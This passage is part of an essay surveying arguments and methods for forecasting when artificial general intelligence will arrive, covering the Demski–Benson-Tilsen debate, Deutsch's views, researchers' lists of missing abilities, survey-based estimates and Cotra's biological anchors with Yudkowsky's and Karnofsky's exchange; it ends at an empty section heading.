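Demski's second reply was to Mateusz Bagiński, who had listened to an earlier conversation between Demski and Benson-Tilsen. Bagiński compared the search for AGI to whack-a-mole. Demski could suggest a fix for each flaw that Benson-Tilsen named, but he should expect further flaws that nobody had named yet, and he would need a systematic understanding of intelligence to deal with those in advance. Demski answered that this is true of safety research, where there might be no chance to try again after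 the first mistake with a superhuman system. But he said that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like, so they don't need a complete theory.

This is a good answer to the claim that AGI is impossible without a theory, but it is less useful for a forecast. Bagiński replied in the comments that repeated patching might well succeed given unlimited time and resources, but that the debate was about a 60% chance by 2030. If researchers can keep retrying, they don't need to know in advance what is missing, but a forecaster still has to guess how many retries it will take.

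The third reply was that AI could help to find the missing ideas without being creative itself. Demski thinks AI research has long had too few people to carry out its ideas. A professor's vision may take several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If AI systems could build it in a few weeks, researchers could try every neglected idea in the literature. Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI would speed up the important research but thought it unlikely to do much more than double the pace. Most researchers never have the kind of idea he has in mind, and a lucky one has such an idea once, after a long struggle, so he doubts that ten times the free time would produce ten times as many. Demski asked why he was so sure that progress depends on ideas of that kind, when programmers often make an algorithm ten or a hundred times faster through a series of small improvements.

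Language models need far more text than a child does, which Benson-Tilsen considers a sign that something basic is missing. Demski responded by pointing to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much language as a person hears while growing up. Some of these models have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Benson-Tilsen questioned the relevance of this, since GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Demski thought GPT-2's level was about what to expect from such small training budgets, and that the result at least refuted his earlier belief that networks of this type could not learn so efficiently. The result is evidence against a strict limit on how efficiently these networks can learn, but nobody knows whether the method would keep working at a larger scale.

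Near the end, Demski checked whether each step of his forecast was plausible and lowered it from 50% to about 30%. Benson-Tilsen said he still couldn't see how anyone would arrive at 30%. He compared the forecast to predicting that the first bridge would be built within a few years. He would want to have seen a working demonstration of the bridge's central parts before predicting that, and he did not think language models were such a demonstration for general intelligence.

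### Deutsch and the single idea

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computation, reached a similar view from philosophy. His essay "Creative Blocks" appeared in the magazine Aeon in 2012, with an abridged version at the Oxford Martin School (2012). Deutsch is certain that AGI is possible because, as he understands the laws of physics, a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object, including a brain, to any level of detail. Yet he thought the field had made no progress in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been in 1950.

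Deutsch blames bad philosophy. He thinks people are set apart by their ability to create new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that they do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that no amount of observation can produce an explanation by itself. A reader in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* gives the example of someone in the 1990s who notices that every year so far has begun with the digits 19 and expects this to continue. A person who knows how calendars work would not make that mistake. On Deutsch's account, programmers who want a machine to invent explanations must first understand how people do it, and they don't. Deutsch (2019) also rules out the machine doing it some other way, arguing that anything that thinks, biological or artificial, must create explanatory knowledge in fundamentally the same way. *Knowledge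 creation and its risks*, a summary of one of his talks from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, accordingly includes the claim that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

The gap could be large without containing many ideas. Deutsch thinks it is "plausible that just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", although it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has ever had. Humans can create explanations and, he believes, apes cannot, so the information for creating them must lie in the fairly small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

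This argument probably makes the remaining step look smaller than it is. The genetic differences show what evolution added to an ape's brain, but programmers do not have an ape's brain to start from. A commenter on the Benson-Tilsen debate used the same comparison to argue for shorter timelines, saying that chimpanzees already had nearly all the necessary architecture and that the rest was mostly a matter of scale. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had no idea how anyone could know that. Deutsch's position does not include a date.

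Marcus Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, restates Deutsch's position in the language of machine learning. He argues that progress toward AGI is limited by theory and not by data or scale. His definition of AGI is demanding in an unusual way, since it requires a system that can create and improve explanations without limit but does not mention human tasks. He describes a language model as a set of possible rules for continuing a text:

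$$\mathcal{H} = \{\, p_{\theta} : \theta \in \Theta \,\}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for one choice of the network's adjustable settings, and $\Theta$ for all the choices its design allows. For each choice, $p_{\theta}$ is a rule that gives the probability of every possible next piece of text after the text so far. The network's design, its vocabulary and the longest text it can take in together determine $\mathcal{H}$, the set of these rules. Training picks one member of the set but can't add any, so Thomas concludes that a model can never correct an error if the correction lies outside the set. He thinks a person can invent a new kind of hypothesis.

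The set is fixed, as Thomas argues, but it may be so large that this doesn't matter. The programs one can write in a programming language also form a fixed set, which includes every program anyone will ever write in that language. The formula does not show whether training can find the useful members of the set, which is what matters in practice. Thomas also lists external memory among the changes that would enlarge the set, and developers already add memory and other tools to their models.

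His other argument is about cause and effect. Records show that barometers fall as storms approach, but pushing the needle down does not bring rain. A model cannot learn this from records of the two alone, because different causal explanations can fit the same observations. This standard result in the study of causation limits what a model can learn by passive observation. It applies less clearly to a system that trains by acting and observing the results, or that can run experiments.

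### The claim that AGI is impossible

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Jobst Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go further than Deutsch and hold that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They are materialists, but they claim that computers can only run mathematical models and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a complex system such as a person living among other people.

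The technical part of their argument depends on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an economic example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a gambler who wins as often as he loses is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of his wealth after every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. Almost every gambler ends up near zero.

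Machine learning's guarantees hold only if a model is used on cases from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never satisfies this condition, because it keeps producing situations unlike earlier ones.

They consider two theoretical objections. One is a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. They answer, correctly, that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. The other is Deutsch's own principle that a computer can simulate any physical system. They call this a conjecture and add that simulating a brain would require knowing the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles, which nobody can measure.

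The lack of a guarantee does not show that a system will fail. People also learn from a limited past and then cope with changed circumstances, and Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can do so without preparation. If they are right that the brain is purely physical, at least one physical mechanism copes with a non-ergodic world without containing a complete model of it. They would have to show that engineers can never produce another. The number of particles in a brain does not show this, because it only rules out copying a particular brain exactly.

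Landgrebe and Smith also review evidence that published test scores exaggerate what AI can do. For example, OpenAI found in February 2026 that 59.4% of the 138 programming problems it audited in a popular test had serious flaws. They say that such findings do not prove their thesis. A bad test leaves open whether an AI has the ability it was meant to measure.

### Building without understanding

The human mind is the clearest case of general intelligence arising without a theory, since it evolved through a process that involved no understanding. Capability therefore does not always require understanding. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave Benson-Tilsen the more modest example of farmers, who bred better animals for centuries without knowing how heredity worked.

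Benson-Tilsen answers that breeders choose among animals that evolution has already refined for a very long time, whereas AI developers start from almost nothing. He says he would expect AGI much sooner if they were modifying copies of human brains. He also accepts that a large enough artificial evolution would eventually succeed, but thinks that designing one would take new ideas and that running it would take a great many sequential steps. The example of evolution also calls for caution because its success on Earth may have been extremely lucky. People could not easily tell, since observers exist only on planets where it succeeded.

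Evolution shows that search can replace understanding, but not that anyone has the resources to run the search. Deep learning is more informative about the resources needed, since developers have made rapid progress with it while understanding little of what goes on inside their models. Demski said he had been surprised by how much came from simply making models bigger. Benson-Tilsen's view can be right only if those methods improve the wrong abilities. Demski said they probably differed most on whether near-term networks can represent the important parts of thinking, and whether near-term training data contain enough of them to learn from. If both are true, developers could produce general intelligence without being able to explain it; otherwise, they need a new idea.

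Even then, the wait depends on how many ideas are missing. Benson-Tilsen suggests modelling the date with a mixture of Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for several random events to occur one after another. If AGI needs $k$ more ideas, and researchers find $\lambda$ of them a year on average, the chance that they have all $k$ within $t$ years is

$$P(T \le t) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda t} (\lambda t)^{j}}{j!}$$

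where $T$ is the total wait. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the field finds one such idea every ten years. The chance of having everything within ten years is then 63% if one idea is missing, 26% if two are, 8% if three are, and 0.4% if five are. Someone who thought every number from one to five equally likely would get 20%.

Without a theory, we don't know $k$, but that is no reason to think it is five instead of one. Deutsch, who takes the lack of a theory as seriously as anybody, leans toward one. The result of the calculation also depends heavily on the speed of research. If AI doubled the rate from the first day, which is about as much as Benson-Tilsen thinks likely, the 20% would become 40%.

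### New mathematics

Benson-Tilsen named some things he thought language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years. One was to invent, on their own, many mathematical concepts as interesting to mathematicians as those people invent. Another was to do insightful science unaided. These predictions make his view easier to test than most.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, was an early candidate for a counterexample. In it, a language model proposes changes to a program, and automatic tests decide which versions to keep. It found ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications than any earlier method. Benson-Tilsen asked the commenter who raised it whether any of the results came from something other than grinding through algebra, and the commenter did not think so. Demski was unimpressed too, because he expected language models to make this kind of trial and error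 more efficient.

Another commenter later asked whether Benson-Tilsen had changed his mind now that AI systems had solved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The commenter also cited a paper on a geometric inequality that its author had discovered and proved in collaboration with AI. Benson-Tilsen replied "Very little / hard to evaluate", and said that he had not looked at the results closely. He pointed out that proving something new does not always require inventing a concept. He said he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking concepts from the models' reasoning and building further theory on them, but added that even this might be possible without much progress toward general intelligence.

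That last remark makes Benson-Tilsen's position harder to refute. Demski had complained that people can always redefine creativity as whatever AI has not done yet, and Benson-Tilsen was preparing to do the same with his own test. He may be right that each success is weak evidence, but enough successes should add up to a substantial change of mind.

The Erdős solutions do suggest progress on a weakness that Demski had described. He said in 2025 that when he asked models to prove something new, they usually produced an argument with a basic logical error, often assuming what they were supposed to prove. A correct solution cannot contain that error. If the problems really were open, there was also no published solution to copy, so the results count against the idea that language models only reproduce slight variations on their training data.

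These problems are a weaker test of whether a system can invent concepts. Each is a precise question, and mathematicians can check proposed solutions. Benson-Tilsen expects AI to be good at tasks with such clear goals and reliable scoring. A system might solve one of these problems by combining known methods, without inventing a concept that is useful elsewhere.

Landgrebe and Smith do not discuss AI-produced mathematics. They predict that machines will not cope with text sequences absent from their training material, and a correct solution to an open Erdős problem would count against that prediction as worded. They could reply that mathematics has explicit rules, which they have always accepted that computers can handle, while conversation and everyday life are different. Deutsch would probably ask who chose the problem, and Erdős chose the ones that the commenter listed. The Decoder's *Physicist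 David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his view that human thinking is mainly a matter of choosing one's motivations, and that nobody can test for AGI the way they test software.

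## The view that researchers can name and size what is missing

Many people who build AI systems think they can tell what is missing without a theory of intelligence, because they watch their systems fail every day. Hassabis, one of the most prominent, put AGI at about 2030, give or take a year, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school. He said that "we can see what extra things are needed to be done". A contractor estimates when a house will be finished in much the same way, by listing the remaining jobs, judging each one by how similar jobs have gone, and allowing for surprises.

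### What builders can see

An AI assistant might ask for the same client's address every morning, repeat a mistake its user corrected last week, and have no more information about the firm after six months than it had on the first day. An engineer would trace what seem to the user like three separate faults to one cause, which is that developers train the model, freeze it and release it, and nothing it encounters afterwards changes it. Diagnoses like this let researchers trace many complaints to a few causes. People inside the laboratories also find out before the public which of these causes are being overcome.

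Researchers' sense that something is missing has sometimes been right. Around the release of GPT-4 in 2023, some felt that AGI needed something more, according to *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, a blog post that collects remarks by leading figures in the field. Reasoning models and tool use followed, and both added a great deal. But identifying what is missing is harder than sensing it. The post quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman as saying "it's hard to know what we need".

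Hassabis's team at DeepMind once judged a gap better than outsiders did. In 2016 it began trying to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. By then biologists had spent fifty years working out the structures of about 150,000 of some 200 million proteins. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that most people thought it would take at least ten or twenty years to get enough data and the right algorithms. His team thought that methods like those it had used for the board game Go could work with less data, and its AlphaFold system made the breakthrough within about four years. However, protein folding had a clear objective and many known answers to check against, and AGI has neither. Hassabis also chose the example after it had worked.

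Insiders had more trouble judging progress in an earlier case, DeepMind's first big project, a program that learned Atari games from only the pixels on the screen. For what felt like six months, though Hassabis says it may have been two, the program could not win a single point at Pong. He wondered whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and before long it was winning whole games. Hassabis concludes that once a method works at all, researchers can usually improve it. That is a good reason to trust builders' estimates for abilities where current methods already work to some degree. But just before the program won its first point, Hassabis, who headed the project, could not tell whether success was months or decades away, as Yudkowsky would have predicted.

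### The lists and the dates

Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, published the fullest recent version of Hassabis's list, from an interview at Davos in January 2026. Hassabis thought AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He said it remained to be seen whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough, but if pushed he would say it wouldn't. His estimate therefore runs from zero to two missing ideas, a wide range for a forecast. On the illustrative figures in the previous section, going from one missing idea to two cuts the chance of AGI within ten years from 63% to 26%.

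Four other well-known researchers have given dates that can be compared with his. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. Andrej Karpathy was also on OpenAI's founding team. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes closest to thinking that current methods are enough.

| Researcher | What is missing | Time to AGI | Date of statement |
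|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, long-term reasoning and planning | 5 to 10 years | January 2026 |
| Sutskever | Learning that generalises as well as a person's | 5 to 20 years | November 2025 |
| Karpathy | Continual learning, better handling of images and sound, competent use of computers | About 10 years | October 2025 |
| LeCun | Understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning, planning | Several years, perhaps 10 | October 2024 |
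| Amodei | No particular item; he expects the present rate of improvement to continue | 1 to 2 years | January 2026 |

The lists overlap considerably. Hassabis and LeCun both name memory, reasoning and planning, and Hassabis also thinks AGI will need a model of how the physical world works. But they disagree about whether to extend the existing system or start again. Hassabis is sure that today's kind of large model will be a key part of AGI, and he rejects what he describes as LeCun's view that such models are a dead end.

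The dates are also less closely tied to the lists than they appear in the table. In January 2025, Hassabis named reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and the ability to invent hypotheses, and said AGI was probably three to five years away. A year later at Davos, he said five to ten. In February 2026 he said five to eight, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). Sharma, in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, gives his list from the same event as consistency, continual learning and long-term planning, with creativity as a further test. In the later Stanford conversation, he gave a date of about 2030. Over about a year and a half, the latest year in his range moved from 2030 to 2036, then to 2034, then to 2031, while the list changed much less. Kanchwala reports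 a still shorter estimate of two to three years.

Some of this movement is reasonable. At Davos, Hassabis set a very high standard, under which AGI would have to produce a theory like general relativity, found a new genre of art and control a body as well as an athlete does. By the time he spoke at Stanford, he had seen AI agents become useful in people's work, and he said several things he had expected later had already arrived. A forecaster should respond to such news, but if he could estimate the size of the missing pieces with any precision, a few months of news probably wouldn't move his date by several years. During the same week at Davos, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, which is hard to reconcile with a range that starts in 2031.

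Karpathy explained his own figure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel by saying that the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and that when he averaged it all out, it felt like a decade. He has worked in the field for about fifteen years, so his feeling is some evidence. But people usually learn to trust such feelings by seeing how earlier ones turned out, and nobody has yet seen how a forecast of AGI turns out.

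Sutskever's reasons are harder to examine. When Patel asked him how a machine might learn the way people do, he said he had many opinions, but that this was one of the machine-learning ideas people do not discuss freely. He may know something that justifies his range of five to twenty years, but nobody outside his company can check. Hassabis hedges more openly. In a remark quoted in *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, he says DeepMind divides its effort about equally between scaling and innovation, and he bets that AGI will need both.

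### Continual learning

The missing ability that researchers name most often is continual learning, which means learning from experience after release without losing earlier knowledge. Today's models do a limited version of this. They can use whatever is in their context window, the text they can take in at once, and developers can let them save notes to read later, but neither changes the model itself. Hassabis wants a model that does change over time, and he told Kantrowitz that the technique for this "has not been cracked yet".

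His reason for thinking AGI needs continual learning is close to a definition, since he takes "general" to mean able to learn new things in any domain. He also thinks a great assistant has to understand the person it works for. A broader practical argument is that people are of limited use on their first day in a job and become valuable over months, as they learn how the place works. A model without continual learning can't build up this knowledge, though it can look some of it up.

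A large enough context window might do the same job, because a model could reread everything that had ever happened to it, but the computation required is one obstacle. A standard transformer compares every piece of text in the window with every other piece, so a window ten times longer needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Engineers have found designs that need less computation, and how far these can go is an open question. Hassabis would prefer a system that keeps only what is important, as he says the brain does.

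Progress so far is partial. DeepMind's game-playing programs, such as AlphaZero, improved by playing against themselves, but Hassabis points out that games are much easier than the real world. In January 2026, Google released Personal Intelligence, which lets its Gemini assistant use a person's data. Hassabis called it "the first baby steps" and said he wanted something deeper than putting that data into the context window.

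Other researchers have worked on forgetting. A neural network stores its knowledge in numbers that many facts share, so training it on something new can damage what it knew before. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on unrelated general-knowledge questions. After ordinary retraining, its score fell by 89%. They then tried a network with a large bank of memory entries and changed only the entries most specific to the new facts. That model learned just as much, and its score fell by 11%.

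That is a big improvement, but it doesn't show how much of the problem is left, because continual learning seems to be several problems. A useful system would also have to learn from a handful of examples, whereas developers train today's models on trillions of words. It would have to decide which experiences are worth learning from. If it worked on month-long projects and found out only whether each had succeeded, it would receive at most one bit of information a month. If a thousand copies worked for a thousand firms, somebody would have to combine what they had learned without leaking any firm's secrets. One discovery might solve most of these problems, or each might take years to solve.

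Longer lists share this uncertainty. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a list of arguments for pessimism, warns that its entries may overlap because some challenges could be special cases of more general ones. The number of entries is therefore weak evidence of how many ideas the field needs.

### Obstacles that are not on the list

Lists of known obstacles leave out any that will appear only after researchers have overcome the known ones. Continual learning is a mild example, because researchers have known since the 1980s that neural networks forget. Users had little reason to care that chatbots didn't learn from conversations when the chatbots could barely hold a conversation. This became a leading complaint once models were good enough that people wanted to use them as workers.

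In principle, there is a way to estimate how many items nobody has listed. Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If few of the second batch have marks, the lake must hold many fish that nobody has caught. The estimate is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \, n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two catches, $m$ is the number of marked fish in the second, and $N$ is the total. Suppose two researchers each list six obstacles to AGI and four appear on both lists. The formula gives nine obstacles in all. Between them they have named eight, so one is still unlisted.

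The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch and that the two catches are independent. An obstacle that stays hidden until another is solved cannot be on either list. Researchers also read each other's papers and interviews, which makes their lists agree more than independent lists would. Both problems make the estimate too low, so agreement among researchers is weak evidence that they have found everything.

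Lists of what is missing can also include things that AGI doesn't need. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that probably his only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years was how well transformers worked for language. He had not expected a system to learn so much from the internet without acting in the world, either through a robot or in a simulation. A list of requirements written in 2010 could easily have included a body, and language models have since made a lot of progress without one. The known obstacles set a lower bound on the gap only if AGI requires overcoming all of them.

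Even when researchers list the right items, they may misjudge how hard each one is. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort and don't notice how hard they are. Arithmetic and chess feel difficult because people did not evolve to do them.

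Hassabis describes something similar in current models, which can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes in elementary mathematics if someone phrases the question a certain way. He notes that human experts do not usually fail at simpler versions of the problems in their own field. It is unsafe to assume, as people naturally do, that a machine able to solve the hard version of a problem can also solve the easy one.

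If the usual explanation of Moravec's paradox is right, and older abilities are harder to reproduce in machines, continual learning may be very hard. Even simple animals learn from experience, so the ability must be extremely old. But the age of an ability is an unreliable guide to its difficulty. Vision is ancient too, and after 2012 computers improved at recognising objects in photographs much faster than most researchers had expected. Moravec's paradox is a good reason for researchers to distrust their sense of what is difficult, but it doesn't give them a better estimate.

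### Asking many researchers at once

Pooling opinions might help if individual researchers make different mistakes. The 76% figure given at the start comes from the best-known recent attempt, a survey that AAAI (2025) ran for a study led by 24 experienced researchers. The question was about scaling up all current AI approaches, not only language models.

Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about 20% were students, so the sample does not represent the people who build the largest models. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body), so the 76% probably comes from fewer than 475 people. AAAI warns of this self-selection in its results on embodied AI.

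Even a better sample would have shown only whether researchers think a gap exists, not how large they think it is. Hassabis leans towards thinking scaling will not be enough, so he could have answered "unlikely" with the majority and still forecast AGI for 2030.

Other answers in the survey show how hard it is to be more specific. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone would not be sufficient, and 61.8% estimated that human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques, which are methods based on explicit rules and logic. It is unclear what would count as half of a reasoning system. Today's models write programs and send proofs to checking software, which is symbolic, so even people who know how these systems work could disagree about whether they meet the requirement.

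From 2012, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked AI experts he met what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past twenty years. *AI Progress Estimate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, gives the typical answer as 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration in progress. Melanie Mitchell, who had worked on reasoning by analogy, said 5%, and a researcher in robotic grasping said less than 1%.

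If progress continues at a constant rate, and a subfield covered a fraction $f$ of the distance in twenty years, the remaining wait in years is

$$T = 20 \times \frac{1-f}{f}$$

This gives 180 years for 10% and 380 years for 5%. Hanson thought AGI would probably take even longer, because it would need human-level ability in most subfields, not just the typical one.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate. If the speed of progress had been doubling every ten years and continued to do so, the same answers would imply a wait of only 30 to 39 years. Hanson's respondents would probably have noticed that much acceleration, since it means a fourfold increase in speed over the twenty years. Only one reported any, in the slowest-moving subfield, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). Even if progress has been steady, it may not remain so. AI Impacts' *Conversation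 with Robin Hanson* gives one of his reasons for expecting it to. He thinks progress is not "lumpy", because no academic field, judged by citations, advances mainly through a few giant leaps. A reader replying on Overcoming Bias saw the history differently, with researchers thoroughly exploiting each new technique and progress then slowing until the next one arrives.

The answers also depend on who gives them. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the method to Hanson's survey and to a larger one from 2016, assuming in both cases that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. The implied wait was 372 years for Hanson's respondents and 36 years for the larger group. Such different results from similar experts, only a few years apart, show that the method does not measure the distance very well.

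Enough time has passed to check the forecast. At the same pace, a subfield that had come 5% of the way by 2012 would have reached 8.5% by 2026, and one that had come 10% would have reached 17%. Figures this low are still believable for robotic grasping. Hassabis said in January 2026 that robotics was "still way off" human physical ability, though a month later he expected significant breakthroughs within two or three years. The figures are not believable for language, because systems that hold long conversations, write software and prove major theorems have surely come more than 17% of the way.

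Mitchell's subfield, analogy, is harder to score. Her early work used puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?", which language models now solve easily. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis found that several GPT models did much worse when the alphabet was scrambled, while people still did well. Those models are now several generations old. Whatever the right percentage is today, much of the progress came from outside her subfield. Researchers designed the transformer to translate between languages, so a specialist in analogy reviewing twenty years of work in her field had little chance of predicting that progress.

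## The view that measured trends can replace a theory

A forecaster can avoid having to predict which subfield progress will come from by measuring the output of the whole field. This requires a proxy measure (a measurable quantity that stands in for general intelligence), its growth rate, and the threshold at which AGI would follow. Similarly, parents can estimate when a child will outgrow a bed from the child's height, growth rate, and the length of the bed, without knowing the biology of growth.

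The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. From studies of the retina, he estimated that a human brain performs about $10^{13}$ operations a second. He projected that supercomputers would reach that speed in about 2010, and expected human-level AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, according to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Moravec's hardware projection was therefore only about two years off, but human-level AI did not follow.

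The method is still attractive because, with exponential growth, even a large error in the threshold moves the forecast date by relatively few years, as with the resource gap. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second. That is 2,000 times Moravec's figure, but the difference is only eleven doublings, or eleven years if computing power doubles annually.

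### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a neural network to do work comparable to a brain's. This is far more than the computation needed to run a brain, which Moravec had estimated, because a network has to process a huge number of examples before it is useful. Her target was "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This defines AI by its effects rather than its abilities, but Yudkowsky and others have discussed her forecast as one about AGI.

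GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about $10^{23}$ operations to train. Nobody knew how many more transformative AI would need, so Cotra based her estimates on several quantities from biology, which she called anchors:

- **Lifetime.** Training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while a person grows up. Cotra's median was about $10^{28}$ operations with the methods of 2020.
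- **Neural network.** The network is about the size it would need to be to match the brain's computation. The cost then depends on how many examples it needs and how long each one lasts, so she made separate estimates for tasks lasting seconds, tasks lasting years and lengths in between.
- **Genome.** The network has about as many adjustable settings as the human genome has units of information. According to the French AI safety centre CeSIA, Cotra's median was about $10^{33}$ operations, and she gave this anchor a weight of 10%.
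- **Evolution.** Training takes as much computation as all the nervous systems in the history of animal life, a figure above $10^{40}$. Nearly all of it comes from nematode worms.

She gave the anchors a combined weight of 90%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, explains that the remaining 10% covered the possibility that all of them were far too low.

To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra compared them with the largest training run that anyone could afford in each year. In outline, the probability that training is affordable by year $y$ is

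$$P(T \le y) = \sum_i w_i \, P\!\left( C_i(y) \le \frac{S(y)}{p(y)} \right)$$

$T$ is the year in which training becomes affordable, and $w_i$ is the weight on anchor $i$. $C_i(y)$ is the number of operations that training would take if anchor $i$ were right and developers used the algorithms of year $y$. $S(y)$ is the most that anyone would spend on one training run, and $p(y)$ is the price of one operation, so $S(y)/p(y)$ is the number of operations they could buy. Better algorithms lower $C_i$, while cheaper chips and larger budgets raise $S/p$. The probability for each year is the weighted share of the estimates $C_i(y)$ that $S(y)/p(y)$ exceeds.

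*Biological Anchors*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median earlier, to about 2040, with roughly 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She said the change came mainly from further thought and conversation, not from events in the world. The method depends heavily on judgment if a forecaster can move her median by ten years without much new data.

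### Whether a brain's computation is relevant

Yudkowsky thinks the anchors have almost no bearing on when AGI will arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. To show why that isn't enough, he invents a law under which the minimum IQ required to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Even someone certain of this law couldn't predict when the world will end without knowing the current minimum.

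Yudkowsky also compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that chips and brains use energy very differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently, and thinks comparing their computation looks more sensible only because we know less about how they use it.

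The anchors could still be useful if they were equally likely to be too high or too low, but Yudkowsky thinks they are probably too high. Knowledge of how to build AI accumulates, so researchers find methods that need less computation than today's most efficient one, on which the estimates are based. Cotra allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computation required halves every two or three years. Yudkowsky replied by applying that assumption to the past. It implied that researchers using 2017 methods could have matched GPT-2 with about twice the computation, and that researchers using 2006 methods could have reached professional level at Go with 8 to 16 times as much as DeepMind's AlphaGo used. He found both implausible. A steady halving describes refinements to a method fairly well, but some inventions make possible what earlier methods couldn't do with any realistic amount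 of computation.

Finally, Yudkowsky noted that Cotra's median was thirty years away, which fits a half-joking rule he credits to Charles Platt that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Yudkowsky had broken the rule in 1999, when, at nineteen, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky had misread the estimate's purpose. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* treats the anchors as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. He argued that by the time a company can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably have built transformative AI that way or by a cheaper method nobody has thought of yet. New methods would then bring the date forward without undermining the estimate. Cotra had said much the same in her report, although she adjusted in the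 other direction for different reasons and treated her median as a rough central estimate. Karnofsky defended the idea of a bound at more length in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method.

He was less impressed by Platt's rule. His own median was forty years, and he knew people who had studied the same report and settled on fifteen or less. He also thought Moravec deserved more credit. If AGI arrives around the middle of this century, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 will have been much closer than the common view that AGI was not worth thinking about.

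A soft upper bound addresses Yudkowsky's point about methods that need less computation, but the bound holds only if the brute-force method would eventually work. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't, and that GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, however large developers made it. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design was a strong contender, a position he called "tentative and probably true". Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, but developers changed the training as well as the scale, so the models' success doesn't show how far the original design would have improved with scale alone.

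Evolution did produce general intelligence, but the evolution anchor counts only the computation in animals' brains, so it may not avoid this problem. Anyone repeating the process would also have to simulate a world for the animals to live in, which could take far more computation. Karnofsky also acknowledged that a bound gives people with other reasons for expecting AGI soon no reason to change their minds.

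### What the forecast got wrong

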